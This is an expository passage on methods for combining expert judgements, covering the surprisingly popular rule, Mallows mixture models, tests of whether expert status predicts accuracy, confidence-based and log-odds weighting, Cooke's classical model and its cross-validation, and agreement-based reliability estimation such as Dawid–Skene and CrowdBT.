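The first three formats did best with Partial-SP, with no statistically significant difference between them. The "best two" format therefore lost little, if any, accuracy, although it collected only 12 pairwise judgements per subset instead of 20. But 16 raters per question is a small sample, so the formats may still differ in accuracy. Asking only for the best item in both parts gave clearly worse results.

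Hosseini and colleagues compared the two methods with Borda, Copeland, maximin and Schulze, a rule that compares items through chains of pairwise majorities. They measured accuracy by Kendall tau and Spearman correlation with the true order, and reported the results in charts without giving the numbers. On both measures, Partial-SP did significantly better than Aggregated-SP and the ordinary rules. Aggregated-SP matched Schulze and beat the other ordinary rules. The advantage was especially large for paintings, where few people know the prices.

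The subsets make the correlations hard to interpret. Hosseini and colleagues built each subset from the true order by taking every sixth item. One subset contained the items in places 1, 7, 13, 19 and 25, and another contained those in places 7, 13, 19, 25 and 31. They say that the overlap lets the methods compare items across subsets, but this works only within six separate groups of six items. No rater compared items from different groups, so no chain of comparisons links the groups.

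The methods can still produce a ranking of all 36 items because every group has one item from the true top six, one from the next six, and so on. If everyone answered perfectly, the items within each set of six would have identical records and their order would be a guess, so the average Kendall tau could be at most 0.86. A real panel couldn't build such evenly matched groups, because it doesn't know the true order. All the methods used the same groups, so the comparison is still fair, but the experiment doesn't show how accurately any of them would rank 36 items in practice.

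### Experts and non-experts around the same truth

To explain the answers, Hosseini and colleagues use a concentric mixture of Mallows models. It has two groups of raters whose rankings centre on the same true order, but the experts stay closer to it. If a share p of the raters are experts, then

probability of a list = p × φ_E^d / Z_E + (1 − p) × φ_N^d / Z_N

Each term is an ordinary Mallows model with its own error setting, φ_E for experts and φ_N for non-experts. Hosseini and colleagues also estimated how far each group's predictions were from the truth. Experts ranked accurately but predicted that others would rank inaccurately, as the surprisingly popular rule requires. Non-experts' own rankings and the rankings they predicted were both inaccurate.

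Hosseini and colleagues estimated that the share of experts was below 20%. They did this by measuring how far each response was from the known true order, so a panel without an answer key couldn't identify its experts this way.

Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan (2024), in *Surprisingly Popular Voting for Concentric Rank-Order Models*, found that three groups fit the same data significantly better than two. The third group's rankings were between the experts' and the non-experts' in accuracy. Adding more groups improved the fit only slightly.

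The model can't represent the problem that motivated the rule, which is a majority that shares a mistake, as in the Philadelphia question. As long as both error settings are below 1, even the non-experts are more likely to order any pair correctly than incorrectly, so ordinary majorities would find the truth if the panel were large enough. In simulations with 1% experts, Hosseini and colleagues found that Copeland improved as they added raters, though more slowly than the surprisingly popular method. The model can still explain why predictions help a small, noisy panel.

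### How many raters the theory requires

Hosseini and colleagues also give a number of raters that is enough to find the true order of k items with probability 1 − δ:

k! × √(10k × log(2k/δ) / μ)

Here μ is a lower bound on the probability of the least likely ranking. For five items and a 95% chance of success, the formula requires at least 1,950 raters per subset, even if μ is 1, while the experiment had 16. The formula applies to a version that estimates the share of every possible order. Hosseini and colleagues expect the pairwise version to need a number of raters that grows with k² instead of k!, but they haven't proved this.

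The proof also seems to contain a mistake. One lemma, as printed, has the error in an estimated share shrinking with the square of the number of raters, but sampling error shrinks with the square root. A corrected formula would probably require many more raters.

The theorem also requires a minimum share of experts, which rises as the non-experts get noisier. Hosseini and colleagues' initial guesses for the error settings were 0.15 for experts and 0.7 for non-experts. With these values and five items in total, fewer than 1% of the raters need to be experts. But the required share rises very quickly with the total number of items, and with 36 items no minority of experts is large enough, so the theorem doesn't cover the experiment at these settings.

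### When the rule fails

The surprisingly popular rule can only find knowledge that someone on the panel has. Prelec and colleagues say that it selects the best answer given the available evidence, and that this answer may be wrong if the evidence is incomplete or misleading. If all five engineers had overlooked the same special case in a piece of code, their predictions wouldn't have revealed it.

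A mistaken minority can also win. Suppose 12% of a panel believe a false theory that the others have barely heard of, and the average prediction is that 5% believe it. The theory is then surprisingly popular. This can't happen in Prelec and colleagues' model, where everyone knows how common each answer would be in each case, but it could easily happen on a real panel.

The rule also depends on experts knowing that their knowledge is unusual. If the people who said no to the Philadelphia question had expected only 20% of others to say yes, the average prediction would have been 64%. The actual share, 67%, would have exceeded that prediction, so "yes" would have been the surprisingly popular answer.

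Vague predictions do less harm. If everyone predicts an even split, the rule picks the majority's answer. This may be why the rule helped less in the general knowledge study, the only one that Prelec and colleagues ran on Mechanical Turk. The average prediction was between 40% and 60% for 81% of the questions in that study, compared with 22% in the other studies.

Raters who care about the result can manipulate it by predicting little support for their favourite. Prelec and colleagues suggest paying raters under a scheme called the Bayesian truth serum, which rewards accurate predictions and surprisingly popular answers. But many expert panels pay little or nothing, and their members may care more about the outcome than a small bonus.

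Predictions also take time. In Hosseini and colleagues' 2021 experiment, people spent longer on questions that asked for more detailed predictions, although they rated all the formats as similarly difficult. In the later experiment, only the format that combined the best three items with a predicted ranking took significantly longer than the rest. Experts might find the task harder, since predicting how colleagues will rank 20 grant proposals requires some idea of what each colleague knows.

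A Delphi panel would have to collect the predictions in the first round, before the raters see feedback about the group's views. After that, their predictions would mostly repeat the feedback, and nobody could tell which raters had known in advance that they would be outvoted.

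## Experts tested on questions with known answers

Panels often select or weight their members by how expert they seem. Expertise here can mean credentials, such as degrees and years of experience; a rater's own view of how much they know about a subject; their confidence in a particular answer; or their measured accuracy on questions with known answers. Only the last directly measures reliability. The other three are easier to collect, but they help only to the extent that they predict reliability.

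### Status and accuracy in six workshops

In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) tested whether highly regarded experts are more accurate. They ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand for 123 specialists in fields such as quarantine, public health and weed ecology. Participants had 0 to 50 years of relevant experience. After brief introductions, they privately rated themselves and each other from 0 to 10 on how well they expected each person to do on test questions. The study measured each participant's status as the average rating they received from others.

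Each group then answered 5 to 10 factual questions from its own field, whose correct answers came from sources such as unpublished experiments and regulatory databases. For each question, participants gave the lowest and highest realistic values, a best guess, and their confidence that the interval contained the truth. They saw one another's answers, in most cases discussed the differences, and then answered again in private. Burgman and colleagues measured accuracy by how far the best guesses were from the truth, rescaled so that each question counted about equally.

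Participants' ratings of their own expertise agreed closely with their peers' ratings of them. The correlation ranged from 0.68 to 0.94 and was high even in workshops where most participants had heard only a one-minute introduction from each person. In most workshops, peers' ratings correlated more closely with years of experience than with publications or qualifications.

These ratings were a poor guide to accuracy. In the table, a positive correlation means that people with higher status were more accurate:

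| Workshop | Participants | Questions | First answers | Second answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 10 | 0.39 | −0.12 |
| 2 | 24 | 10 | −0.22 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 13 | 8 | −0.19 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 25 | 5 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 20 | 6 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| 6 | 14 | 8 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

None of these correlations is statistically significant, and Burgman and colleagues conclude that only testing can identify the accurate people. But the workshops were small, and with 20 participants a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be significant. Across all six workshops, the pooled correlation is about 0.19 for the first answers (95% interval from just below zero to 0.37) and 0.18 for the second. The true link between status and skill is probably a little stronger, because 5 to 10 questions measure a person's accuracy only roughly.

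Status therefore seems to be a weak but perhaps not useless guide to accuracy. At a correlation of 0.19, the higher-status expert would be the more accurate one in about 56% of random pairs.

The group's average answer after discussion did about as well as or better than the best-regarded member, although in workshop 5 that member came second in the group and slightly beat the average. This comparison favours the average because Burgman and colleagues used the best-regarded member's answers from before the discussion, and discussion improved accuracy in all six workshops.

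A later study of the Great Barrier Reef, *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, found a similar pattern among 76 participants. Their titles, employers and ages made no clear difference to their accuracy. However, the 54 who had published at least one paper or technical report seemed better calibrated than the other 22, meaning that their intervals contained the truth about as often as they claimed.

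### Self-ratings and confidence

People's ratings of their own knowledge of a topic and their confidence in a particular answer don't predict accuracy equally well. Lee, Steyvers and colleagues (2012), in *Inferring Expertise in Knowledge and Prediction Ranking Tasks*, asked 70 undergraduates to rank items, such as ten countries by area. The students also predicted the final order of 32 American football teams and the order in which 20 contestants would leave the television show *Survivor*. They rated their knowledge of each topic from 1 to 5 beforehand, and their confidence in each finished ranking afterwards.

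The table shows how strongly three measures correlated with the accuracy of the rankings. A later part of this section explains the last column.

| Task | Knowledge, rated beforehand | Confidence in the finished ranking | Reliability estimated from agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| US holidays by date | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| Countries by area | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| Constitutional amendments | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
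| US cities by population | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| US presidents | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| World cities by population | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.56 |
| Football teams | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| *Survivor* contestants | – | – | 0.40 |

Confidence predicted accuracy better than general self-ratings did in six of the seven tasks that allow a comparison. (Nearly all the students gave themselves the lowest rating for *Survivor*.) The difference makes sense, because people who have just ranked ten presidents know how many they had to guess. But most of the correlations are modest.

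Self-ratings are still the standard in some fields. In *RATE*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for software that matches reviewers to papers. It uses 1,055 ratings in which researchers judged their own expertise on a paper from its title and abstract. They call such ratings a gold standard. Self-ratings are a sensible measure of familiarity, but the benchmark doesn't test whether familiar reviewers judge papers more accurately. It also has only one rating for 640 of its 825 papers, so it can't show which of two reviewers suits those papers better.

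### When to follow the most confident rater

The psychologist Asher Koriat showed in 2012 that when two people disagree, taking the more confident person's answer improves accuracy on questions most people get right but reduces it on questions most people get wrong. He found that people's confidence in an answer depends on how many other people would choose it, whether or not it is correct.

Suppose that when two people disagree, the one with the more popular answer is the more confident 70% of the time. On a question that 70% of people get right, two randomly chosen people are both right 49% of the time and disagree 42% of the time. Following the more confident person gives the right answer 49% + 0.7 × 42% = 78% of the time. On a question that only 30% get right, the same rule gives the right answer 9% + 0.3 × 42% = 22% of the time, which is worse than asking one person at random.

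Ralf Kurvers and colleagues studied the same rule in medicine in 2016, using more than 20,000 diagnoses by over 140 doctors looking for breast cancer in mammograms or for skin cancer. They combined independent diagnoses either by majority or by following the most confident doctor. Both methods were more accurate than the best doctor in the group when the doctors had similar accuracy, but not when their accuracy differed too much. If one doctor is much better than another, the weaker doctor's confident mistakes can override the better doctor's correct diagnoses.

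Following the most confident rater is therefore reasonable when the raters are similarly skilled and most of them get that kind of question right. It is risky when a misconception may be common, or when a panel mixes strong and weak raters and nobody knows which are which. However, confidence doesn't always favour the majority. In the previous section's model of the Philadelphia question, the few people who knew the answer were also the most confident, though the surprisingly popular rule required their predictions as well as their confidence.

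### The best weights when accuracy is known

If a panel knows how accurate its members are, probability theory gives the best weights. Suppose that raters answer a yes-or-no question independently and that both answers are equally plausible beforehand. A rater with accuracy p is p / (1 − p) times as likely to say yes when yes is true as when it is false. Each yes therefore multiplies the odds of yes by that rater's p / (1 − p), and each no divides them by it. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the best rule is a weighted vote in which each rater has the weight

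log(p / (1 − p))

Halpern, Kehne and colleagues, in *Aggregating Binary Judgments Ranked by Accuracy*, start from the same likelihood calculation. A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. If a panel has one rater of the first kind and two of the second, the best rater outvotes the other two together, so the weighted vote is right 90% of the time. A simple majority is right 79.2% of the time:

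- All three are right: 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 32.4%
- The best rater and exactly one other are right: 0.9 × 0.48 = 43.2%
- Only the two weaker raters are right: 0.1 × 0.36 = 3.6%

The weighted vote gains almost 11 percentage points, but only if the panel gives the large weight to the right person. If the panel instead follows one of the weaker raters alone, it is right only 60% of the time.

In practice a panel has to estimate accuracy, for instance with a short test. The next table includes a panel that gives its members ten test questions and then follows only the top scorer, choosing at random among ties:

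| Rule | Accuracies 90%, 60%, 60% | Accuracies 70%, 60%, 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Best weights, accuracies known | 90.0% | 70.0% |
| Follow the top scorer on a ten-question test | 87.1% | 65.3% |
| Simple majority | 79.2% | 69.6% |
| Follow one of the weaker raters | 60.0% | 60.0% |

A ten-question test is enough to find a rater who is far better than the others. When raters differ only slightly, the test often picks the wrong person, and a simple majority vote does better.

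Halpern and colleagues consider panels where only the order of the members' accuracy is known. One of their rules counts votes from the most accurate rater to the least and chooses the answer that had the largest lead at any point. If the best of three raters disagrees with the other two, each answer leads by one vote at some point, so the rule gives a tie. This is reasonable because the order alone doesn't determine which answer is more likely to be correct. The best rater's answer is more likely if the accuracies are 90%, 60% and 60%, but less likely if they are 65%, 64% and 63%.

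In their simulation of ten raters with accuracies from 50% to 70%, the best weights gave the right answer 76.7% of the time, and this rule gave it 76.1% of the time. A majority vote that broke ties against the least accurate rater was right 74.6% of the time. Knowing every rater's accuracy therefore added only about two percentage points over a nearly unweighted vote.

The weighted Kemeny rule uses the same weights for rankings, with p as the share of pairs that a rater orders correctly. Suppose that, of the five engineers who ranked the code snippets, B and E order 75% of pairs correctly and the other three order 65% correctly. B and E then have a combined weight of 2.20, compared with 1.86 for the others, so snippet 7 moves ahead of snippet 3. Nothing else in the consensus changes, because no other majority was that narrow.

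Trusting the wrong person can do more damage in a ranking than on a single question, because one heavily weighted list can change the order of many pairs at once. A rater may also be reliable on only some items. For example, a weight that an engineer earned on string-handling code may be too high for geometry.

### Cooke's classical model

The best-known method for weighting experts by a test is the classical model, which Roger Cooke developed for engineering risk studies in the 1980s. Experts estimate the quantities that the study is about and also answer seed questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For each question, an expert usually gives three values, which they judge the true answer to have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four bins, with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of containing the true answer.

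The calibration score compares these probabilities with how often the answers to the seed questions fell into each bin. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, gives the formula. For N seed questions, the mismatch is

T = 2N × the sum, over the four bins, of s × log(s / p)

where s is the share of answers in the bin and p is the bin's stated probability. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large, using the standard chi-squared approximation. It ranges from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

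An expert could score well on calibration by giving very wide intervals, so the model also has an information score, which rewards narrow intervals. For each question, the information score is the sum over the bins of p × log(p / r), where r is the share of the range of plausible values that the bin covers. This range contains all the experts' values and the true answer, plus a 10% margin on each side. An expert's weight is proportional to the calibration score times the average information score.

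The table shows three invented experts with ten seed questions each. The calibrated expert's 90% intervals cover 40% of the plausible range, and the other two experts' intervals cover 20%.

| Expert | Answers outside the 90% interval, of 10 | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 2 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 79% |
| Overconfident | 4 | 0.10 | 1.15 | 0.12 | 20% |
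| Very overconfident | 6 | 0.002 | 1.15 | 0.002 | 0.4% |

The calibration score varies much more than the information score, so it largely determines the weights. In most applications, experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get no weight. Organisers choose the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score on the seed questions. Calleo notes that this usually leaves one or two experts with nearly all the weight.

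Low calibration scores are common. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate. Calleo found that 75% of 453 experts in an older set of 45 studies had calibration scores below 0.05.

### Whether tested weights beat equal weights

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, compared the classical model with equal weighting in the 33 studies, using the product of the calibration and information scores. When they scored both methods on the questions used to set the weights, the model won in all but one study. This test is too easy, because the weights had been fitted to those answers. They then set the weights with 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the rest, for every possible split,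 and the model still won in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the set to 49 studies, and the model won in 42.

The classical model won these comparisons because its intervals were narrower, not because it was better calibrated. In the 49 studies, its average calibration score on held-out questions was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights, but its forecasts were much more informative.

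The design of the test seems to favour narrow intervals. About half of the 33 studies had ten seed questions, which leaves two for each test, and two questions can't reveal much overconfidence. If the calibrated expert in the table were perfectly calibrated and then halved the width of every interval, the intervals would miss the truth 41% of the time instead of 10%, assuming normally distributed errors. On a two-question test, the expected calibration score would fall from 0.56 to 0.32, but the information score would slightly more than double, so the expert's expected overall score, the product of the two, would rise by about 18% even though they had become badly overconfident.

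Some better evidence for the classical model comes from held-out questions. With half of the questions held out, which makes the test of calibration stricter, the model still won in 22 of the 33 studies. Colson and Cooke also cite an earlier analysis of 75 million held-out predictions, in which the model's middle estimate was closer to the truth than the equal-weight one 74% of the time. That comparison ignores interval width, but the 75 million predictions come from reusing the same questions in many different splits.

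For middle estimates, how a panel combines its answers may matter more than how it weights the experts. Cooke and colleagues found that a simple average of the experts' middle estimates typically had 1.65 times the error of the classical model and 1.46 times the error of an equally weighted combination of the experts' full probability distributions. So when both methods used full distributions, equal weights had only about 13% more error than the classical model, whose weights seem to have been set with the same questions used to measure the error.

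Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, was the first to ask how the model performs on questions not used to set the weights, and also questioned whether it encourages experts to report their beliefs honestly. Clemen removed one seed question at a time, predicted it from the others, and found that the model did better in 9 of 14 studies, a result that could easily be due to chance. Cooke (2008) called performance beyond the seed questions the most important issue Clemen raised, but later argued that removing one question at a time is biased against the model.

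Colson and Cooke illustrate the bias with a coin. One expert gives heads a probability of 80% and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both have predicted equally well, so they get equal weight and the combined forecast is 50%. Removing a toss always shifts weight towards the expert who gave its result the lower probability. If the tester removes one tail, the first expert gets four times the second's weight, and the combined forecast for tails falls to 32%. The tester then scores that forecast on the removed tail.

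Critics also argue that nobody can construct a measure of expertise reliable enough to justify unequal weights. *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), a reply to Bolger and Rowe's critique along these lines, objects that they made no use of the public data on experts' performance. Those data show real differences between experts. When Cooke and colleagues randomly reassigned answers among the members of each panel, the members differed far less in performance than in the real panels. But the answers came from one set of questions per panel, so this doesn't show that the experts who did better on those questions would also do better on the unknown quantities that the study was about.

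Another problem, according to Calleo, is that the calibration score assumes the seed questions are unrelated. In one study, eight of the 21 seed questions asked about terrorist attacks in 2016, each for a different region. If attacks unexpectedly rose everywhere, even a well-calibrated expert would miss many answers. Calleo estimates that the 18 to 21 questions in each of three such studies carried only as much information as 11 to 13 unrelated ones, though the figures depend on how the relationships between questions are modelled.

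Correcting for this made the scores fairer but didn't improve the forecasts in Calleo's simulations. Dropping the cut-off mattered more. Performance weights had 13% to 19% less error than equal weights on new questions without the cut-off, but between 6% less and 1% more with it. Relying on one or two experts seems to lose most of the benefit of testing them.

The quality of the best expert also matters. In the 33 studies, the classical model's held-out score was typically 54% higher than that of equal weights when the best expert had a calibration score above 0.05, but only 14% higher otherwise. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) similarly reports that, for panels of AI language models, equal averaging was competitive when all the models were strong but became fragile when unreliable ones were included. Both results fit the earlier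 table, in which testing helped only when one rater was much better than the rest.

### Estimating reliability without known answers

Many panels have no seed questions, because nobody knows the right answer to any question like theirs. They can still estimate reliability from how often raters agree. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard method in 1979, for cases in which several doctors assess the same patients. For yes-or-no questions, a simplified version works as follows:

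1. Start with the majority's answer to each question.
2. Estimate each rater's accuracy as the share of their answers that match.
3. Use those accuracies to recalculate how probable each answer is.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, counting uncertain answers fractionally, until the results stop changing.

CrowdBT, which Xi Chen and colleagues introduced in 2013, applies the idea to rankings. It takes the probability q that item i beats item j from the Bradley–Terry model, and gives each rater a reliability η. The probability that the rater puts i above j is

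η × q + (1 − η) × (1 − q)

A rater with reliability η = 1 follows the model, one with η = 1/2 is guessing, and one with η = 0 consistently reverses the order. The method estimates the items' strengths and the raters' reliabilities at the same time, so it can use a ranking from someone who sorted the list from worst to best.

Lee and colleagues used a similar approach. In their model, every item has a position on a line, and each person perceives the positions with random error, which is larger for some people than for others. The last column of their table shows that a person's estimated error size predicted accuracy much better than self-ratings or confidence did. However, the estimates came from the same rankings whose accuracy they predicted. When a group's consensus is close to the truth, a ranking near the consensus is also near the truth. The correlations of 0.9 therefore show that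 the method can find the best rankings in a group without an answer key, but not that the same people would do well on another list.

In 2019, Kurvers and colleagues found that people whose answers were more similar to everyone else's tended to be more accurate, in data that included cancer diagnoses and geopolitical forecasts. This depends on the average person being right more than half the time. The answers alone can't establish that, because they would fit equally well if right and wrong answers were swapped and each person's accuracy were 1 − p instead of p.

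The method is therefore circular, and a correct dissenter can lose influence. Suppose four raters learned the same mistaken rule, so they give identical answers to ten questions and get four wrong. A fifth rater gets all ten right but agrees with the others on only six, so the method estimates the fifth rater's accuracy at about 60% and the others' at nearly 100%. In fact, the fifth rater's accuracy is 100% and the others' is 60%. Weighting by the estimated accuracies would give the fifth rater even less influence than a simple majority vote does. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is unlikely to work when most people share a false belief.

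Thin coverage also makes a rater's accuracy hard to estimate. A rater who shares only four items with the rest of the panel can be checked on just six pairs. If the rater's true accuracy is 75% and the pairs are independent, the observed share will typically be off by about 18 percentage points. There is also an 18% chance that the rater will order all six pairs correctly, which would give an estimated accuracy of 100% and an infinite weight. Adding one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong one lowers that estimate to 87.5%, but the resulting weight of 1.95 is still well above the correct 1.10.

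A few seed items, whose answers are already known, would help with the circularity if mixed in with the real ones, because they could show that the dissenter was right. Panels that estimate quantities can often use measurements not yet published. Seed items are much harder to find for panels that judge the merit of grant proposals or the importance of research areas, because the answers may never become known.
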